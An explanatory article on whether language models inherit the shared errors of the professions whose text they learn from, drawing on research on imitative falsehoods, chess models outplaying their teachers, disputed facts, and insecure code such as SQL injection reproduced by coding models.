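# Do language models inherit the blind spots of the professions they learn from?

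## What a professional blind spot is and how a model could inherit one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of human text, much of it by professionals writing about their own subjects. Imagine a financial newspaper whose reporters work with company accounts every day and write reliable stories about quarterly earnings. The paper also covers foreign elections, but few of its staff know the countries concerned, and its reporters make mistakes, often by expecting the candidate investors prefer to win. Would a model that had learned from every issue repeat these mistakes when asked about an election?

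A *source community* is a group that writes much of the text on some subject and shares training, habits and incentives. The paper's reporters belong to one, and physicians and programmers belong to others. A *blind spot* is an error or omission that most members of the community share, in the same direction. *Inheritance* means that a model makes the community's error because it learned from the community's text. That causal link is the hardest part to establish, since a model and a profession can get the same thing wrong for unrelated reasons.

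### How a model learns from text

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the larger, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge text collection from the tokens before it. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, and the collection is seldom a balanced sample of what people know. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, TypewriterLM, which learned only from English text from 1700 to 1913. Of its 54 billion tokens, 97.7% came from one collection of digitized books, whose contents depended mostly on what Harvard's library held. Parliamentary debates supplied 0.36% and court proceedings 0.07%.

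Prediction rewards a model for reproducing what a community writes, whether or not it is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

where *p* is the distribution of the training text and *p̂* the model's own distribution. Truth does not appear in the formula. Say that 80% of the articles containing a certain sentence end it with a falsehood and 20% end it correctly. A model that gives the two endings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50. A better-informed model that reversed the two numbers would have a loss of about 1.33, and training would push it back toward the falsehood. The surrounding text can soften this, because a model may learn that textbooks end the sentence one way and tabloids another. Its answer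 then depends on which kind of document the question resembles.

*Post-training* is the later stage, in which developers use examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers. It can remove errors learned in pretraining, but it can also introduce material that was absent from the pretraining text. This is easiest to see in models trained on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on text from before 1931 and then had a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles, the numbered-list style of web articles. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a source passage written before 1914.

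Talkie also shows fairly directly that a model's knowledge depends on its training text. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. The two scored similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. It is less certain whether talkie also reproduces its period's misjudgments. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that a second world war will happen. This is suggestive, but it remains an anecdote without a count of what writers before 1931 expected. The filtering was also imperfect, and the model picked up some details of that war.

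### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot can be a *shared false belief* that members of the community state as fact. For example, the newspaper's reporters might assert that markets foresee election results. It can also be an *omission*. The paper might print nothing false about a country but ignore it until its bonds fall. Or it can be a *bad default practice*, a way of working that people repeat without asserting anything, such as asking two bank analysts and nobody else what a vote means.

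Each kind requires a different test. A direct question will reveal a false belief. Only someone who knows what a full answer would contain can spot an omission, and the model may well guess at what is missing. A bad practice shows up in the model's work, and a model might state the correct rule when asked but break it in the next task.

The historical models provide a simple demonstration of inherited omissions. Luo and colleagues measured the probability that several models assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat across the whole period. The researchers created this gap on purpose, whereas a profession's omissions are patchier and harder to find.

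How errors are spread across sources also matters. An *independent error* is particular to one source and tends to cancel out when many sources are averaged. Many sources make a *systematic error* in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of these two kinds of error on small models trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%.

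At 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correct solution got 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. So the model partly filtered out the random errors but not the consistent rule. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution in either condition. Against another false rule, which made only the first step of a calculation wrong, the correct solution did better, at 55.6%. Krestnikov does not fully explain why. Sums with two rival answers at equal frequency are also very different from a newspaper archive. But a professional blind spot is more like a consistent false rule than random errors, and in this experiment training on prediction alone did little to make the model reject such a rule.

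### Experts outside their field

The newspaper's trouble with elections is a familiar problem in which competent people write about subjects outside their field. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls people epistemic trespassers when they are competent to judge in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. Competence here means having enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers ran studies and did not find the promised effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

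Experts also trespass, less conspicuously, when they answer what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, predicting how an election will affect a currency requires knowledge of both politics and markets, and a markets reporter has only the second. Ballantyne argues that experts who notice they are in this position have reason to be less confident unless they have a defence, such as knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks people can seldom reasonably claim any of these. Research on learning suggests that skills don't transfer easily between fields, and someone whose skills do transfer still lacks the other field's evidence.

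The economics writer Noah Smith disputes much of this in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He argues that outsiders bring benefits Ballantyne leaves out. They think of new solutions. In one study Smith cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters each had more novel ideas about uncomfortable safety gear for the other groups' fields than for their own. Outsiders also force incumbents to improve, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And they are freer to break a consensus, as the journalist Zeynep Tufekci did when she correctly argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, against health authorities' guidance.

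Smith's other objection, which is more relevant to the study of models, is that communities of experts largely judge their own expertise, and some of them are wrong together for years. If so, a profession's agreement cannot be the standard for finding its blind spots, and text by outsiders may even contain the correction. The objection does not make Pauling right, though, and it gives a model no way to tell Pauling from Tufekci, since both wrote confidently about medicine from outside it.

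Readers have the same trouble with newspapers. In his speech "Why Speculate?", the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) called it the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect". A reader sees that the journalist has understood nothing about a subject the reader knows well, then turns to international affairs and trusts what he reads there. Crichton had once discussed the effect with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and admitted that he used the name to make it sound important. The speech offers no data. Crichton concluded that the rest of the paper is almost certainly not worth reading either, but a reader who accepted this would also miss our newspaper's good reporting on earnings. A reader does better to ask how often the paper is right on each subject, and a user who catches a chatbot in an error does better to ask the same about the chatbot.

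### Imitative falsehoods

Much of the short history of this idea in machine learning starts from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training text. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access.

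Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror. One would expect this if the larger model had learned human text better, including its superstitions. But Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so they might instead have collected questions whose form happened to confuse it. To check, they changed one to three words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better, as usual. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. A separate family of models that had not been used to choose the questions also got worse with size.

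These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for many of the errors, but they do not trace any answer to particular documents. The misconceptions are also mostly popular ones that belong to no profession. Lin and colleagues do mention a similar problem in a profession, programming, where models learned to write buggy code from programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

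Four years later, Kalai and colleagues listed the copying of errors from training data, or "garbage in, garbage out", as one of several causes of false answers. They noted that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is unclear whether it also reduces mistakes that are common only within a profession. The people who rate answers can recognize that a broken mirror doesn't bring seven years of bad luck, but they may not know that a specialist's standard answer is wrong. Raters from the same profession may reward that answer.

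### Four tests, and what else could explain the error

To show that a model has inherited a profession's blind spot, one needs four things:

1. **Independent knowledge of the truth.** The profession's own opinion will not do.
2. **A measurement of the community's error.** Someone must have established how often its members get the matter wrong, and in which direction.
3. **The same error in the model.** The model errs in the same direction on the same items. A similar overall error rate is too weak.
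4. **A change in the text that changes the error.** Researchers add, remove or replace some of the training text, hold the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the error moves.

Meeting the third test does not prove inheritance. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about writing systems from four families of models and found that all four leaned in the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes this to web text, which it treats as the one thing the four have in common. That is a reasonable inference, but developers at different firms may also post-train their models in similar ways, and as Levine and colleagues point out, many models learn partly from the output of other models. Only the fourth test can separate these routes. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that evaluating finished models does not explain where cultural errors entered,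 so researchers also need causal studies of training choices.

Four rival explanations come up often. One is *plain incapacity*. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14812 instead of 152,643, an error it did not learn from any community of writers. Kalai and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. If a more capable model with similar training data doesn't make the error, incapacity was probably the cause.

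*Missing knowledge* is harder to separate from an inherited omission. Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once. Such errors are scattered. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. If a model has inherited an omission, its answers should instead be good on topics the community writes about a lot and poor on the rest.

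*Prompt wording* can also affect whether a model makes an error. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the instructions placed before a question significantly affected GPT-3's truthfulness, so an error that appears under one phrasing may be weak evidence about the training text. Researchers usually check for this with paraphrases and lightly edited control questions.

The last rival explanation is *post-training*. Earlier work had found stronger cognitive biases in models after post-training than before, which suggested that post-training was the cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using 32 biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example instructions and on the other's, and repeated the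 training with three random seeds. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only the instructions. The same held for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

This counts against post-training as the main source, at least for such biases in models of that size. Post-training still had large effects on what users would see. On a measure of whether prior belief sways a model's judgment of valid arguments, which runs from −1 to 1, post-training moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. The two base models also differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the text. Pretraining the same model on different collections would be a cleaner test, but Itzhak and colleagues decided it was too expensive. Talkie and its modern twin are such a pair, though their makers compared them on general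 abilities and not on the errors of any profession.

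## Chess players and simulated experts: when a model outdoes its teachers

A model can make fewer mistakes than the people it learns from. In the best-known demonstration, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained three models on the chess games of fairly weak players, and two of the models played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. If the same thing happened with models that learn from journalists and physicians, professional blind spots would be a small problem. Whether it does depends on how errors are spread across the sources, and chess is a favorable case.

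### Chess below a rating ceiling

Zhang and colleagues used about a billion human games from the website Lichess, played in the first ten months of 2023. They made three training sets, leaving out players rated above 1000 in the first, 1300 in the second and 1500 in the third (stronger players have higher ratings). They trained a model of 50 million parameters, ChessFormer, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They gave the model no board, rules or ratings. To measure its strength, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. The model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

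The result depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program picks from a model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program picks moves in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 passed them only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not pass it.

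Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. The researchers compared the 1000-ceiling model's moves at the lowest temperature with those it would have made at a temperature of 1. The lowest temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player often plays sensibly for a while and then blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, the best move can still be the most common one in a position where many of them go wrong.

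Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its teachers were too much alike. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, players' moves were less varied the higher the rating ceiling was. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 by more than slips, because the 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that others at that level lack too. This is plausible, though three training sets are few to test it on.

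A hint of the effect had appeared earlier. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes Maia, a set of networks that learned from human games sorted by rating. The one meant to play at about 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. Since 2024, chess researchers have used the ChessFormer result without necessarily testing it. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) played a newer model against the 1500-ceiling ChessFormer, and the newer model won 163 of 200 games. But it had learned from players rated 1800 and above, so the match doesn't test whether a model can outdo its teachers.

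### How a low temperature works like a vote

Suppose that *k* experts write equal shares of the text on a question *x*, and that expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y*|*x*). A model that learned this text perfectly would give each answer with the experts' average probability:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. An average can't exceed the highest score, so under these assumptions a model can't outdo its best teacher by pure imitation.

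A lower temperature changes this. In its usual form, a temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Setting *T* = 0.5, for instance, squares every probability, which widens the gap between the most common answer and the rest. As *T* approaches 0, the most common answer's probability approaches 1, as if the experts had voted. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit. They prove that a model beats all of its experts at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the most common answer beats them all.

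They then prove that this happens in two cases. One is a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks at random. The other is a group of experts who are each right about their own subject and answer at random about everything else. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition, that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. This must mean that different experts give different wrong answers. If a hundred journalists never read each other's work, but their training gave each of them a 70% chance of making the same mistake, that mistake would win the vote.

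Suppose 30% of the sources on a question are right and the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has 10%, so the right answer is the most common and a low temperature favors it. If the 70% all give the same wrong answer, a low temperature favors that answer instead.

Now suppose the press has published 900 articles on a foreign election, 30% of them right, and regional specialists have published 100, 90% of them right. Suppose also that all the wrong articles make the same mistake. Of the 1,000 articles, 270 + 90 = 360 are right, so a model that learned this mix perfectly would be right 36% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 this falls to 0.36² / (0.36² + 0.64²), or 24%, which is worse than the press on its own.

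| Chance of a right answer | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% right, errors scattered over seven answers | 30% | 56% | 92% |
| 30% right, one shared error | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 900 press articles and 100 by specialists | 36% | 24% | 9% |

The specialists would have to write more than 450 articles, a third of the new total, before the right answer became the most common, and more articles from the press would make things worse.

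Even when most voters are right, shared errors reduce what a vote is worth. A theorem published by Condorcet in 1785 says that a majority becomes ever more reliable as voters are added, provided that each is right more than half the time and that their errors are independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this to a model that attempts the same mathematical problem *N* times and takes the majority answer. If the errors of any two attempts have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes is effectively

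$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With *ρ* = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes. By the same formula, 900 newspaper articles would be worth 3.3.

Votes among different models have this problem too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this partly to attractive wrong options in the multiple-choice format, so the agreement doesn't establish that the models learned their errors from lawyers.

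Krestnikov trained small models on right and wrong solutions to mathematical problems. The largest of the main models, choosing the most likely next character each time, solved 52.8% of new problems when the wrong solutions contained random errors, but 35.5% when they followed one consistent false rule. In pairs of one right and one wrong solution, models preferred the wrong one 72% of the time when solutions following the false rule made up 60% of the training text, and 90% of the time when they made up 80%. This is direct experimental evidence that changing the text changes the error, as the fourth test of inheritance requires.

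### Three ways to outdo the experts

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outdo its sources. In *denoising*, the experts all write about the same things and their scattered errors cancel out, as in chess. In *selection*, the experts know different subjects, and the model's answer on each subject comes from those who know it. In *generalization*, no expert knows the answer, but the model works it out by combining what several of them know.

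To study these routes, the researchers built a network of fictional facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the real names with made-up ones so that the model could not already know any of the facts. The network had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with a partly wrong copy of the network, wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences about the true facts.

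In the denoising test, every expert knew the same proportion of the facts in the network, and a random substitute of the right type, such as a different country, replaced each fact an expert did not know. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% correctly at a temperature of 0 but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1. Both results match the theory. They also depend on the substitutes being random, which left the 100 experts with no false belief in common.

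Generalization was harder. The researchers asked two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had won, where one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. They used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. After training that included 80,000 two-step examples, each within a single expert's knowledge, it answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple statistics. More varied phrasing in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the middle step raised the score to over 60%.

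The experts in that experiment wrote nothing false, so it doesn't show how a model generalizes when its sources share an error. A model that combines facts might detect that a profession's mistaken belief conflicts with something else it has learned, or it might derive further mistakes from that belief.

Denoising can't correct a blind spot, which is by definition an error that members of a community make in the same direction. Selection can work even if nearly everyone in the press is wrong, as long as some other community is right and the model gives that community's answer. A model that answered the election question as the regional specialists do would be right 90% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 it would be right 99% of the time, because the vote would then be among people who mostly know the answer.

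What would make a model do this? Abreu and colleagues give a necessary condition for the case of two experts, *a* and *b*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

Here *r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>a</sub>*) is expert *a*'s expected score on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that text on *x* comes from *a*. The condition requires that, on average, the better expert on a question also writes more about it. Our election example does not meet this condition. The press scores 0.6 lower than the specialists and its share of the text is 0.8 higher, so the product of the two differences is −0.48.

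However, the condition is an average over all questions, so strong results on one subject can hide weak results on another. Suppose half the questions on a test are about elections and half are about company earnings. The press is right about earnings 95% of the time and writes 99% of the articles on them, while the regional specialists are right about earnings 30% of the time. A model that blends the two groups is right on about 65% of the whole test. It beats both the press, at 62.5%, and the specialists, at 60%, even though it is right about elections only 36% of the time.

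In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert more accurate on some clusters than on others. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the network overall. The researchers then varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert who was right about 5% of the facts in a cluster included a fact from that cluster only 5% of the time it came up. At lower settings, experts wrote more about things they did not know. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

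Most of the selection here took place before training, because non-experts rarely wrote about the field. Financial newspapers, by contrast, do write about elections. The experiment is also a weaker test of shared misconceptions than its framing suggests. Abreu and colleagues motivate it by noting that people outside a field often have the same wrong ideas about it, but the errors they describe are again wrong answers of the right type, and no rule made non-experts choose the same wrong answer. The near-perfect accuracy in this setting may therefore be partly due to denoising.

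When the wrong people write most of the text, a model needs some other way to favor the right ones. It could pick up clues from the wording of a question or the style of a document, or developers could label documents by source. There is some evidence that models can learn whom to trust, at least in simpler tasks. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, studied fine-tuning on labels from annotators of very unequal quality. Their method treats a label *y* from annotator *i* as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among *K* options:

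$$\text{chance of label } y \;=\; w_i\, m(y) + (1-w_i)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where *m*(*y*) is the probability that the model itself gives to *y*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. The method learns the reliabilities along with the model, and all it needs to know is who gave which label. In some simulations, one annotator who was right 90% of the time faced two who were right 10% of the time. Across 162 simulated settings of this and other kinds, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152, by 5.0 percentage points on average. It also beat majority voting on three sets of real labels from crowds of mixed quality.

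A version of the method for several tasks learns a separate reliability for each annotator on each task, which is roughly what one would want for a newspaper that covers earnings well and elections poorly. But when the simulated annotators made systematic errors, each made a different one. The method infers reliability from the labels, so it might well rate a majority with a common error as reliable.

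*Mixture of Masters* (2026) compared selection with averaging in chess. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on the games of individual grandmasters and trained a router to choose among them for each position. The combination scored up to 3 points higher than a single model made by averaging the grandmaster models' parameters, on a scale of playing strength where the individual grandmaster models ranged from 57.8 to 65.6. It also beat a control version whose models were trained on the same games shuffled at random, so keeping the players apart helped beyond just having several models and a router. Chess games have known results, though, which gave the router an advantage over anyone training on news, where an old article doesn't show whether its election forecast came true.

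### When the majority account crowds out the others

Large language models learn from far messier collections than these. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models would favor the most prominent account of an event in their training text, whether or not it was correct. Its modest evidence was that GPT-3 tended to name common entities, such as America, when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

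*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a benchmark for a closely related problem. It has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. The researchers looked for pairs of web documents that gave incompatible answers to the same question, searching among documents that a standard quality filter would have thrown out. They kept a question only if both answers also had support from an authoritative source elsewhere, such as Wikipedia, and human reviewers checked the result. Models had to answer without access to documents.

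The best of the 32 models, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did so on just over 50%. Lack of knowledge was seldom the reason these three models fell short on the rest. They gave exactly one account, and nothing false, on 45% to 47% of the questions and failed outright on fewer than 3%.

Larger models did better, but much of their gain came from answers that gave only one of the two accounts. Between the smallest and the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of questions answered with both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, while the share answered with only one rose from 17.0% to 59.2%. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for giving both accounts by 14 percentage points, but slightly lowered the scores of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In some cases, a model came to treat one account as the consensus while reasoning and left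 out the other.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their collection supported each account. An increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the less common account went with a rise of 15 percentage points in answers that gave both accounts. A similar increase for the more common account went with more answers that gave only one. These are correlations, though they would be expected if the majority account crowds out the other. The counts are also limited to a public collection, since most developers don't disclose what their models learned from. The finding fails the fourth test of inheritance, and no single profession wrote the text.

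A minority account may also be wrong. ElephantBench accepts both August 26 and August 27, 1910, as Mother Teresa's date of birth, but a sample question published with *Blind Men and the Elephant* attributes one of the dates to sources that mistook her baptism for her birth. A model that leaves out the wrong date has arguably given the better answer. ElephantBench therefore measures whether a less common account survives training, not whether the model picks the true one. Testing for a professional blind spot would require questions on which the minority is known to be right.

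In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu reached a similar result with different material. They tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes. Overall, reasoning made the models worse at this.

An account that a model leaves out may still be stored in it. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* uses ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but fails to recall. Many of the leading models' errors were failures of recall. If this holds for minority accounts, a more specific question might bring out what specialists wrote, even where press accounts outnumber theirs. Models also differ in which facts they recall. At least one of the 32 models on ElephantBench gave both accounts on 81.2% of the questions, but picking out that answer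 requires already knowing which one is complete. No model gave both accounts on the remaining 206 questions.

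## Programmers: code that works but is not secure

Programming is a good place to look for inherited errors because programs, like chess games, have results that anyone can check. An attack on a program either succeeds or fails, whatever programmers believe. Models have also learned from an enormous amount of code, much of it from GitHub and similar sites, where people mostly post code because it does a job. Few of them had to think about what a hostile user might do with it.

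Database queries provide a simple example. Suppose a website looks up a customer by name, and a programmer builds the query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This works when the name is Ada. But if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the query returns every customer. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the query. To prevent it, the programmer puts a placeholder in the query, as in `WHERE name = ?`, and passes the name separately, so the database never treats the name as part of the command. Both versions find Ada, so someone who checks only that the code works has no reason to prefer the second.

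Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran an automatic security checker on 113,811 Python functions from GitHub. It flagged about 6% of them, some for building database queries by joining strings. Many functions do nothing an attacker could exploit, so the overall rate can be low even when most functions of one kind are unsafe. This matters because a model learns how people write each kind of function. If 50 functions in a thousand query a database and 30 of those join strings, the unsafe queries appear in only 3% of all the functions but in most of those that query a database.

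Sometimes programmers even come to believe that insecure code is safe. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced the history of a short JavaScript program that lets visitors download files from a folder. It joins the folder's location to whatever path the visitor requests, so a request containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", can reach files elsewhere on the computer. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010. Programmers warned about the flaw in online comments in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the code and replied that it was safe. Their tests missed the flaw because web browsers and other common tools remove the `../` before sending a request, but an attacker can use a tool that doesn't.

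The vulnerable code spread to programming courses and to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, where one page containing it had more than 758,000 views. The researchers found 1,756 GitHub projects with the flaw and confirmed each one by attacking a running copy. They then asked several chatbots to write the same kind of program, and 76 of the 80 results were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure version, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable.

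This case meets the first three tests of inheritance unusually well: an attack proves that the code is insecure, the researchers counted the programmers' errors, and the chatbots made the same error on the same task. But the chatbots were older, including GPT-3.5, and nobody trained a model without the flawed code. A model might also arrive at such an obvious-looking solution without copying it, as some of the programmers may have done.

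### The same lines, written by people and by models

Two early studies compared models with people line by line. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They collected 153 vulnerabilities with recorded fixes from C and C++ projects. For each, they cut the file off just before the vulnerable lines and let Copilot continue. It reproduced the original vulnerability about 33% of the time and the fix about 25% of the time. It was more likely to write vulnerable code when the original vulnerability was older.

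Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but their comparison favored Copilot. The sample contained only places where a person had made a mistake, so the people could only score zero. It left out places where a person had written safe code and Copilot might not have.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues studied ordinary bugs that a programmer can fix by changing a single statement, such as a wrong variable name. They gave Codex, the model behind Copilot, the code that came before each of 16,899 such bugs. Most of its completions matched neither the bug nor the fix, but it produced the known bug up to twice as often as the known correct code. It gave the two about equally high probabilities, so the probabilities did not help to tell them apart. Adding automatically written comments to the code lowered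 the ratio of bugs to fixes, even when the comments described the buggy version, so part of the error came from the wording of the prompt.

In a follow-up with seven models, including GPT-4o, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. Exact matches like these suggest that the models had memorized the files. Single-statement bugs took around 240 days on average to fix, long enough for the faulty versions to end up in training data. But a wrong variable name is usually one person's mistake and not a habit of the profession, so a model that repeats it has copied a document, which is a narrower failing than inheriting a blind spot.

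### Frontier agents in 2026

Today's leading models work as agents, which read a project's files, write code, run it and correct it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, one task was to rewrite a function, another a whole file, and the third a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether known attacks succeeded against it.

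The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. On the SQL injection tasks, the six averaged 19.4%. Claude Fable 5 was also the best at handling all three versions of a vulnerability, but it did so for only 12% of vulnerabilities.

One attempt by the model Kimi-K3 shows that careful work can still produce insecure code. The model had to rebuild a component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It noticed that a corrupt archive would wrongly count as a success, fixed the problem and wrote 33 checks, all of which passed. The code also passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked. But all four attacks succeeded, because the model had read the uploaded files with a function that lets a file create objects inside the program.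 None of its 33 checks used a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same function.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much everyday AI-written code is secure. Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases, with large projects and fixes spread over several files, and every task came from code where a programmer had already made a mistake. They also didn't give the tasks to people, so we can't tell whether a typical professional would have done better.

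The benchmark provides some direct evidence of copying. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each of the six models and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 reproduced code word for word most often. In a task from the image library libheif, five of the models wrote a loop that stopped when a list was empty. GPT-5.6-Sol left out this check, as the original vulnerable code had, and its program crashed on every malformed image. A weaker model succeeded on the same task, so GPT-5.6-Sol's failure was probably not due to a lack of ability.

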